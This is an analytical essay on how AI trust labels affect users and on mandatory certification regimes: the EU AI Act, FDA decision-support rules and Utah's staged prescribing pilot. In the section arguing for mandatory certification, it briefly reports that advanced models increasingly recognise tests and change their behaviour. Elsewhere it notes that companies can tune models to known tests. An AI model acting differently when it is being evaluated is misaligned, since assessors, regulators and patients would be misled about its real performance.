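In the early days of online retail, some shops displayed WebTrust, a seal that attested to their business and security practices. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which consumers who saw the seal also expected better products, which the seal did not cover. Someone who sees a security certificate on a chatbot may likewise expect better answers.

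A mark can also go out of date. The Digital Trust Label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time, but a company could replace the model behind a chatbot between audits. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, reports that the experts wanted monitoring tied to updates, while the lay users preferred annual checks. The lay users also viewed certification more favorably than the experts did.

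### Stated trust in labelled systems

Scharowski and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the population by age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the label, answered questions about it, and rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

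| Rating from 0 to 100 | Without label | With label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the label has a stronger effect when more is at stake, but the high-stakes ratings also started lower and had more room to rise. As a share of the remaining distance to 100, trust rose by about 18% for high stakes and 20% for low stakes. For willingness to use, the shares were 18% and 16%. The label may therefore work much the same way in both cases. Even with the label, people trusted AI less in high-stakes uses than they trusted uncertified AI in low-stakes uses.

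The survey had no control group that rated the AI twice without hearing about a label. People who have just answered several questions about the merits of a label can guess what the researchers expect, so the procedure may account for some of the increase. When asked directly, 81.1% of participants said they would prefer an AI with a label, and 70.9% said they would be more likely to accept its decisions. Only 55.3% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, which suggests that many people welcome a label even if it doesn't cover what worries them.

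*Beyond Black Boxes*, published in *Psychology and Marketing* in September 2026, reports three studies that also found a positive effect. A simple certification label increased people's intention to use an AI system, as well as their cognitive trust (based on reasons) and affective trust (based on feelings) in it. The effect on intention seemed to work through cognitive trust. Labels that listed the principles of trustworthy AI further increased perceived trustworthiness and intention to use, though intending to use a system is not the same as relying on its answers.

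A label can also show how well a product scored. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label with a red, yellow or green circle for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had no label. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the level on the label. People were also willing to pay more for products with better labels, but the labels did not change their opinion of the brand.

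Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random and told participants which seven European criteria they were based on, but not what the thresholds were or how the criteria were combined into one score. Participants therefore could not assess the rating, yet they responded strongly to it. They had little else to judge by, since the products did not exist. Advertising slogans, which appeared with half of the products, made no difference to trust.

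Favourable wording alone seems to affect users less than a certificate does. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then considered three situations in which AI helped a driver. The two groups did not differ significantly in whom they blamed or how confident they would feel at the wheel, but the "trustworthy" group rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. Since every participant read one of the two words, the experiment can't show how either compares with no description.

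### Why some marks have no effect

In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) report that seals generally did not affect people's stated trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Signalling theory predicts this, because a mark can stand in for inspection only if people believe that someone competent inspected the system.

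Practitioners also care about who issues a label. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, a label modelled on the European Union's energy labels. One called it very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". The labelling authority's credibility was one of the main influences on participants' trust, though they disagreed about whether companies could certify themselves.

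Another proposed explanation is that marks help only systems that people don't already trust. In *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) tested seals on websites that differed in how trustworthy they seemed without a seal. Seals made websites below a certain level, the "trust tipping point", seem more trustworthy, but had no significant effect above it. Adam, Lins and colleagues found that certifications also did not make people more likely to register with websites above this level, so the limit applies to behaviour as well as opinion.

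Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect something similar. If all good systems and one in three bad ones obtain a mark, a user who is 95% sure that a system is good should become 98% sure on seeing it. A user who is 50% sure should become 75% sure, and one who is 5% sure should become only 14% sure. The mark should therefore have the most effect on users in the middle. Fischer and colleagues describe the tipping point in this way, with labels working best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at either extreme.

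The evidence from AI supports this explanation only in part. In the Swiss survey, trust rose even for the low-stakes uses that people already trusted more, though by a smaller amount. People's general attitude to AI seems to work in the opposite direction. In Pfeuffer's experiment, a green label raised trust more, and a red label lowered it more, among people more inclined to trust AI in general. People who distrust AI as a whole may see no use in labels that rank AI products.

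The explanation is also too easy to apply after the fact, because a researcher can always suppose that a system was above the tipping point if a seal has no effect. Testing the idea on AI would require varying how trustworthy the system seems before the mark appears, as Adam and colleagues did with websites.

### Investing with a certified adviser

Tausch and colleagues went beyond ratings by asking people how much money they would hand over. They recruited 520 people through a German-based online panel and told them to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and that an online bank had offered to invest any part of it through an adviser. For most participants, the adviser was a program called FinBot, and the researchers varied what people learned about its quality.

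One group read nothing about certification. A second read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that FinBot had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves in a stated way for every possible input. Such a proof could show, for example, that a program never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk. Ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tries. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

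| | No information | Certified | Formally verified | Certified human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Sense of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Users' trust (p = 0.520) and the amount they invested (p = 0.538) did not differ significantly between the three versions of FinBot. The study's subtitle is nonetheless a question about whether verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". That contrast is based on the median investments, which are €15,000 apart. People tend to choose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices can shift a median substantially. The investments also did not differ significantly in a rank-based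 test (p = 0.417).

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect, though. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that certification could have lowered the average investment by up to about €5,000 or raised it by up to about €10,000. For verification, the range is from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000.

The money was also imaginary, so the sums are closer to stated intentions than to behaviour. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a version with real incentives. They also cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such programs called certification or similar credentials very important when choosing an adviser. Such stated preferences may be a poor guide to how people invest.

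The wording may also have weakened the marks. People who read about the TÜV certificate also read that it did not ensure FinBot worked correctly. This is accurate, but few companies would print it beside a mark. The null result may therefore show how people respond to a certificate whose limits are explained.

People who read about the proof did feel they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked than people who had no information about its quality. The researchers welcome this, but they measured only how clear people thought their understanding was. Some of the added clarity may have been an illusion, because few lay people could have learned much about an investment program from a short notice about a proof.

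The investment's result affected trust far more than any certificate did. At the end, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. Trust was about 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though participants read that the market was partly responsible. Rechkemmer and Yin found a similar pattern in their dating experiment, where the accuracy people saw for themselves had more influence than the figures they read.

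### Choosing between systems for real money

In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 330 online participants judged whether photographs showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of 30 rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. After each round they learned whether the decision was right, and they earned an extra £0.10 if it was.

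Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some people saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy badge for each one. The badge showed a high score for every good system and a third of the bad ones. The researchers chose new systems for every round, so nobody could find a good one and stick to it.

The badges had no significant effect on how often people delegated a decision, but they did change which systems people chose. When three of the ten systems were bad, badges cut the odds of delegating to a bad one by about 91%. The reduction was about 60% when six were bad and 55% when nine were.

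| Bad systems out of ten | Extra right answers per ten tasks with badges |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.3 (not significant) |

A mark that helps people choose the best system from a poor selection can't help them when they should choose none. When there were nine bad systems, even one with a high score was probably bad, so people should have stopped delegating, but many continued.

A final group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw a data-quality rating that identified the good one with certainty. They almost never chose a bad system, and they got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. The good system was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Delegating all of them would have given them about five more right answers over the 30 rounds.

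This is the best evidence that a mark can improve decisions, but the badges differed from most certificates. They reported accuracy, which determined people's earnings, whereas a badge for data protection would not have helped them recognise skin cancer. The researchers also guaranteed that the badges were true.

The results also suggest that marks may do more to help people choose between systems than to help them decide how far to rely on a particular system. People who saw ten systems side by side used the badges well, whereas people who saw a single certified FinBot hardly reacted to its certificate. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including the pay and the feedback, so this comparison is only suggestive.

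The experiment also did not allow companies to respond to the mark. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants and led restaurants to improve their practices. With public report cards in healthcare, however, providers could improve their scores by choosing which patients to treat. An accuracy mark for AI could similarly encourage companies to build better systems or to tune them to the test.

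### Systems without a mark

Certification can also change how people treat uncertified systems. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports studies in which people who had seen labelled AI systems trusted unlabelled ones less and were less inclined to use them. Whether this reaction is sensible depends on why the label is missing.

Suppose that 60 of 100 systems are good and that only good ones can pass the test. If every company with a good system applies, all the unmarked systems are bad. If half of them apply, the unmarked systems include 30 good and 40 bad ones, so 43% are good. If only one in ten applies, 57% of the unmarked systems are good, close to the 60% before the scheme began. In the early years of a voluntary scheme, someone who avoids unmarked systems will mostly penalise companies for not having applied.

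Pfeuffer argues for labels with several levels because a missing yes-or-no mark could mean either that a product failed or that nobody has assessed it, and buyers may assume it hasn't been assessed. A red label shows that the product was assessed and rated poorly. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label. They seem to have assumed that unlabelled products were moderately trustworthy, which would overrate bad products and underrate good ones.

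However, a company with a red label would have a strong incentive to leave it off. Labels with several levels solve the problem only if companies must display them. Otherwise, buyers will see green labels and blanks, and a blank will again be ambiguous.

### Whether a mark makes people less careful

A certification mark saves people effort by letting them rely on someone else's inspection. Tausch and colleagues describe the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory in which people either examine a message closely or take a shortcut based on cues such as a seal. Relying on a seal is reasonable when choosing a system, but people may also rely on it when judging the system's answers, and check them less because an expert has approved the system.

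Less checking isn't always harmful. Suppose an uncertified system gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and its users check half of all answers and catch four in five of the errors in those answers. They catch eight errors and miss 12. The next table shows what happens if a certification mark lowers the share of answers they check to 30%.

| | Wrong answers | Errors missed if users check half | Errors missed if users check 30% |
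|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 20 | 12 | – |
| Mark for a more accurate system | 10 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Mark that does not reflect accuracy | 20 | 12 | 15.2 |

If certified systems make half as many errors, users miss fewer errors than before even without checking. But users miss more errors when they check less because of a mark that covers only data protection. Reduced checking is therefore most dangerous when people misread a mark as a guarantee of correct answers.

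The most direct evidence comes from an online study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, people trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones before using them, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.19. They were also less vigilant with certified systems (3.67 compared with 3.87). This gives some support to the worry that certification makes users less careful, although the difference in vigilance was small.

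Certification also stopped having a direct effect on trust or vigilance once people had used the system, and the system's actual reliability then mattered most. This is reassuring for tasks in which people soon notice errors. But someone who asks a chatbot about a legal deadline or a drug interaction may not discover a mistake for months, if ever, and so may keep the first impression the mark created.

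When a certified system performed badly, people were more disappointed than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust. Tausch and colleagues expected the same after the adviser FinBot lost money, but found no clear sign that people turned against a certified or verified adviser more than against the others.

OwnYourAI reports that certification led people to follow correct advice more often, particularly when the system was unreliable, and describes this as more appropriate reliance. But the summary does not include how often people followed wrong advice, so certification may simply have made them more likely to follow any advice.

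Descriptions of a system's quality can change how people use its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, people who saw an AI's advice switched their answers more often if the researchers had described the AI as highly reliable. The description made less difference to people with little trust in AI generally. A certificate might have a similar effect, but most certificates are less specific than a statement about reliability. A higher switching rate alone also doesn't show that people accepted more errors.

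None of these results shows whether people accept more wrong answers from a certified system than from an uncertified one. The robo-advisor experiment had no right or wrong answers, and in the market experiment people delegated a decision before they saw the AI's answer. The surveys measured attitudes to systems that respondents did not use. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same right and wrong answers with and without a mark, let them check the answers, and record how often they followed the right ones and the wrong ones. They could also compare a mark for accuracy with one for data protection, to see whether both make people less careful.

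Professionals might respond differently, but none of these experiments tested how doctors or patients respond when told that a regulator has cleared a medical AI system. A radiologist may know exactly what a clearance covers and keep checking as before. But doctors have reason to respect the regulator, and Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal raised trust among people who trusted its issuer. The marks that most deserve trust could therefore be the most likely to reduce checking.

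## Certification as a condition of use in high-stakes decisions

A law or contract that forbids the use of uncertified systems works even on people who would ignore a certification mark. It prevents reliance on these systems instead of guiding it, so people lose the systems' right answers along with the wrong ones. How many of each they lose depends on the details of the rule.

### The parts of a requirement

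Suppose a health ministry decides that emergency departments may use only certified AI to rate how urgently patients need care. It has to make at least six more choices, each of which stops, delays or narrows some uses of AI.

| Part of the requirement | A possible choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Rating the urgency of emergency patients | Stops uncertified rating tools but not note-taking tools |
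| What the certificate covers | One product, for adult patients | Narrows use to adults |
| Who assesses, and who approves the assessors | Outside bodies that a state agency accredits | Delays every product until enough bodies exist |
| Standard | The tool misses no more than 5% of urgent cases | Stops tools above 5%, even if staff alone miss more |
| Updates | A new assessment for every change of model | Delays improvements as well as harmful changes |
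| Failure | Immediate withdrawal from all hospitals | Stops existing use, perhaps with no replacement ready |

The scope of a certificate matters because a good model doesn't guarantee a good product. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that assessors should examine the deployed system, including its users and the organisation around it, and keep assessing it after release. The results of Bean and colleagues support this, because the models they tested did much better alone than people did when using them. An assessor who tested only the models would have missed the problem. Assessing each hospital's use separately would reveal the most but take the longest.

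A certification standard can do harm if it is set without considering how well staff perform without the tool. For example, staff working alone might miss 150 of 1,000 urgent cases, but only 80 with a tool's help. A limit of 50 missed cases would bar the tool and leave 70 more patients without prompt care. A rule that compared the tool with current practice would allow it, but might also entrench a mediocre level of care.

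Assessors also need enough test cases. If a tool makes no errors in *n* independent cases, they can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an error, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If children make up 5% of the patients, a test of 300 cases includes only about 15 children, and even if the tool makes no errors on them, its error rate for children could still be 18%. The assessor must then either demand more data, which delays the product, or exclude children from the certificate.

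### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessments only for "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The second is systems that are products covered by certain laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside assessment.

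The European Union's amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for both groups.

| High-risk use | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, emergency patient triage and most other Annex III uses | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification by face | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
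| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often an outside body for medical software | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, therefore, the Act does not yet stop anyone from selling a high-risk system that lacks a conformity assessment. Other EU laws, including the one on medical devices, already require their own assessments.

Even when the rules apply, most Annex III systems will not need an outside body to certify them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will check its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration and add the CE marking. Fischer and colleagues accordingly say that the Act does not generally require certification. The amendment's list of categories for outside assessors includes only biometric systems from Annex III.

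Products that contain high-risk AI follow the assessment procedures in their own product laws. If a product law lets a manufacturer assess itself by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so after adding high-risk AI, provided that it also applies standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Where the law requires an outside assessment, a notified body carries it out. A national authority must first designate that body for particular kinds of AI. The amendment has separate codes for image analysis, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents, so an organisation with long experience of X-ray software may not be able to assess a chatbot. To ease the shortage, the amendment temporarily lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions.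 These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

Article 15 of the Act requires a level of accuracy "appropriate" to the system's purpose, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten schemes for governing AI and found that none required evidence of benefit to the people a system serves. They conclude that a system could pass the Act's high-risk assessment without measurably helping anyone.

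A provider whose system fails its assessment can correct it and try again before selling it. After a sale, authorities can impose fines and order the system withdrawn or recalled. The rules will mostly delay Annex III systems while providers prepare their documents. They will stop a system mainly when a provider cannot meet the requirements, or when authorities discover that a self-assessment was wrong.

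### Systems already on the market

The Act treats old and new systems differently. A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model to private employers for years without an assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply at once.

The exemption avoids withdrawing tools that employers already use. But it gives a company with an exempt tool a reason not to improve it, since a significant change would bring the tool fully under the Act. Because AI is improving quickly, the exemption could keep in use the systems that most need replacing.

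Under the amended Article 111(2), high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, even if their design never changes. A new system for a public authority does not get the extra years, although Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* presents this date as the new deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

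Once a provider has assessed a system, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment.

### US device authorisation and its exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates by intended use, but only for medical products. Software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is generally a medical device. A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell such a device unless it is in an exempt low-risk category.

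The most common route is 510(k) clearance, for which the company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical evidence. FDA authorises each product for a stated use and does not apply a single error rate to all devices.

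Some software that helps doctors make decisions needs no authorisation. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the law excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
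- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or carer.
- It is intended to let the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on it.

A program that reads mammograms counts as a medical device. So does one that recommends treatment directly to patients, although other FDA policies exempt some low-risk patient tools from enforcement. Software that matches a kidney patient's records to published guidelines and lists the treatment options can be exempt from the device definition.

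The fourth condition is a legal requirement based on a theory of how people rely on software. FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system, and reasons that this bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore cannot meet the condition. For less urgent decisions, FDA recommends that developers explain the software's data, methods and test results in plain language, and point out any missing patient information.

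The experiments on explanations suggest this may not be enough. In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made lay people agree more even with wrong answers, though a doctor may review a recommendation more carefully. Still, the exemption depends on whether the developer intends the software to enable a review, not on whether doctors carry one out. FDA mentions usability testing only as something some developers may need.

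FDA widened the exemption in practice in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. FDA still does so in principle, but does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance thought it imposed needless conditions and held back new tools. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation.

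A single recommendation saves a doctor time but removes the alternatives that might have made them reconsider. The developer's software also determines that only one option is appropriate, which is the judgement the doctor would need to check.

The line between urgent and non-urgent use can be hard to draw. In one FDA example, software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event is a device that needs authorisation because it forecasts the next 24 hours. In another, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant falls under the lenient policy. A developer whose tool makes forecasts for the next week has no example to follow, and might lengthen the forecast period to avoid the stricter rules.

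### Planned updates and generative AI

A device maker normally needs a new FDA decision before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the updated device must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

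Such a plan suits predictable changes, like retraining an image reader on scans from a new machine. It is harder to write one for replacing a chatbot's underlying model with a successor that does not yet exist, because nobody knows what new kinds of failure the successor will have.

Generative AI is also harder to assess. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these systems accept open-ended requests, do many tasks and can respond differently to similar inputs. A test of a few hundred standard cases covers only a small part of what users may ask.

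FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these problems on 18 August and asked for comments. The paper contains 26 questions and, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is not guidance. One idea is to judge risk on two axes, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes as how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that drafts a leaflet for a doctor to edit would score low on both, and one that orders drugs by itself would score high.

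AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the FDA paper also proposes testing a device's competency on benchmarks, confirming it in clinical use, and monitoring the device after sale in proportion to the risk. Medical schools similarly examine students before they treat patients under supervision.

Another proposal would let developers of foundation models, the large general models on which many companies build their products, lodge a file about a model with FDA so that device makers would not each have to obtain the same information. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that lodging a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

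### Staged permission in Utah

Regulators can approve an AI system for limited use under supervision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments.

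The permission came from the state. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign agreements that relax state rules for a company while it tests an AI product. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew existing prescriptions, and the acne pilot appears to follow the same approach. A state can relax only its own rules, such as those on who may prescribe, so the FDA still regulates any system that is a medical device under federal law.

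The stages allow the use of AI before anyone has proved it safe, while limiting it to narrow uses at first and letting it act independently only later. They also produce evidence from real patients, which laboratory tests can't. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare errors.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one in the first 500 patients |
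|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

If a physician who would notice every serious error finds none in the first 100 patients, the AI's true error rate could still be about 3%. If the physician would notice only half of such errors, the rate could be 6%. Physician approval is an imperfect measure of quality, because even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment chose the right grade less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

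To work as a test, each stage also needs an error rate above which supervision stays in place or the pilot stops, because reaching the 100th patient shows only how many patients have been in the pilot. For skin creams, the short list of treatments limits the harm if this error threshold is set too high. The same patient numbers would be much too low for an AI that prescribed blood thinners.

### A certified triage tool and an uncertified chatbot

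Suppose a hospital buys a certified tool that rates the urgency of adult emergency patients. Its nurses also have a general chatbot on their phones and office computers, but it is not certified for triage.

In the United States, the tool needs FDA's permission because it supports urgent decisions and so does not qualify for the exemption. In the European Union, Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and the tool is probably also a medical device. Under the July 2026 amendment, the provider of a system in both categories must follow the assessment procedure for the product. For most software that guides medical decisions, that procedure involves an outside body.

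These rules largely do not apply to the chatbot because its maker sells it for general use. FDA uses the same reasoning for activity monitors, which are not medical devices unless someone intends or markets them for medical use. A nurse can therefore ask both systems the same question, although only one has passed a relevant test.

The harm from this depends on the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose the hospital sees 800 adults and 200 children. Staff working alone misrate 15% of patients, and the certified tool misrates 8% of adults. Suppose also, for simplicity, that staff follow any AI they consult.

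| What staff do | Wrong ratings if the chatbot errs 20% of the time | Wrong ratings if the chatbot errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Use no AI | 150 | 150 |
| Use the tool for adults and no AI for children | 94 | 94 |
| Use the tool for adults and the chatbot for children | 104 | 74 |
| Use the chatbot for everyone | 200 | 50 |

Under either assumption, the certified tool is far better than no AI. But the hospital does not know which column applies, because the tool's certificate contains no information about the chatbot, and the chatbot's lack of certification means only that nobody has checked it. If the chatbot errs 20% of the time, banning it prevents 10 wrong ratings among the children. If it errs 5% of the time, the ban causes 20 wrong ratings.

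The hospital could test the chatbot itself and write a protocol for using it with children. In the European Union, this responsible approach may carry the greater legal burden. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that makes a general system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original company must normally help with documents and technical access, but the July 2026 amendment confirms that this duty does not apply if the company has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

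Strict rules for official use can push staff towards informal use, which is harder to monitor. A nurse who consults the chatbot unofficially leaves no protocol or test results, and perhaps no record at all. A hospital can block the chatbot on its own computers, but not so easily on staff phones. It can also give staff a supervised version, if the law and the company's terms allow it. The nurse's duty to check the output is a separate safeguard.

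### How systems escape the requirement

Both regimes depend on intended use, so a company can sometimes avoid them by describing its product as "health information" instead of diagnosis, or as a list of options instead of an instruction. The description may reflect a real difference in the product, but it is a loophole if people use the product the same way under either description.

The AI Act also lets providers judge whether some Annex III systems are high-risk. A provider that concludes a system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Cooley reports that the European Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but that lawmakers kept it in simplified form. Authorities can use the register to look for wrongly classified systems, although it does not prevent wrong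 classifications.

The July 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" for regulated products. An AI feature that only assists users or makes a service more efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. To decide whether a feature is exempt, someone still has to predict what would happen if it failed.

Models can also change faster than anyone can assess them. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, an assessment takes nine months, and the company submits its newest model as soon as each assessment ends. The certified version will be two or three releases behind the newest model when it comes into use, and four or five behind by the time the next version is certified. Staff who know that the public chatbot is newer will be tempted to use it, sometimes with good reason.

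Automatic approval of updates has the opposite risk, because a certificate that stays valid through every change of model soon describes a system that no longer exists. A sensible compromise is to repeat a fixed set of tests after each update and require a full assessment only if the results get worse or the intended use changes. But this catches only the failures the tests cover, and a company that knows the tests can tune its models to pass them.

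### Arguments for mandatory certification

Most buyers cannot judge AI systems themselves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good, and a small clinic is unlikely to be better equipped than a professional investor. Hundreds of buyers can rely on one competent outside assessment instead of each making a weak one.

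Outside assessors can also be wrong. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, and that certifiers may come to serve the industry they judge. They propose monitoring systems in use, disclosing conflicts of interest and checking whether different certifiers reach consistent results. These conditions are sensible, but the proposal is untested, and the conditions make certification slower and more expensive than a single test before release.

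A second argument is that certification puts responsibility on the people best able to prevent errors. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers are urging the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument is convincing for faults in a model, since doctors cannot inspect it.

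It is less convincing for faults caused by local use, such as a hospital connecting a tool to incomplete records. The groups also have an interest in the answer, because their members may otherwise be liable. A certificate can blur responsibility if the maker and the hospital both cite it as proof that they did enough. To prevent this, the rules need to state which failures remain the maker's responsibility and which are the hospital's.

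The strongest argument for requiring certification is that it protects people who would choose or use AI badly. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy badges brought no significant improvement when nine of the ten systems were bad, because people kept delegating to systems they should have avoided. Removing the nine bad systems would have left only the one that was right 90% of the time, and no label in the experiment could have helped people who delegated as much as that.

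That result depends on an assessor who can identify the bad systems. When a company assesses itself, as most Annex III providers will, the minimum standard is only as reliable as the company's honesty and the authorities' inspections. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a company can end up aiming only for the minimum, because it gains little by exceeding it. They suggest several levels of certification to reward better evidence. A law could require the lowest level, and hospitals could require a higher one in their contracts.

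Buyers can require certification without a law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how service companies protect data, which became practically compulsory for many suppliers once large customers insisted on it. This example shows that voluntary certification can spread widely, but not that the same would happen with AI or that certified AI would make fewer errors.

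### Arguments against mandatory certification

The main objections concern cost and delay. An assessment costs about the same however many customers a product has. If it costs €300,000, a company with five hospital customers has to recover €60,000 from each, while one with 500 has to recover €600 from each. The requirement can therefore favour large firms even if it treats every applicant alike.

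Lawmakers can reduce this advantage. The July 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and some that are slightly larger, submit simplified technical documents, which notified bodies must accept. A certificate may also help a small company more than a famous one, because buyers have less other evidence of the small company's quality. But simpler paperwork does not reduce the number of patients needed to prove a low error rate.

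Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that leading AI developers already produce much of the necessary evidence, including test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify it. This may be true of the leading developers, but a small firm that builds a triage tool on someone else's model has far less evidence, and much of what it needs belongs to the model's developer.

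The best evidence of delay comes from the European Union, where the assessment system was not ready. The amendment postponed the rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be established, according to its preamble. Under the original dates, providers would have had to comply without knowing exactly how to show compliance. The postponement is evidence of a shortage of standards and assessors, but it doesn't show how long an assessment takes once they exist. No company has yet had to go through the Act's high-risk procedure, so its effect on the supply of AI can only be predicted.

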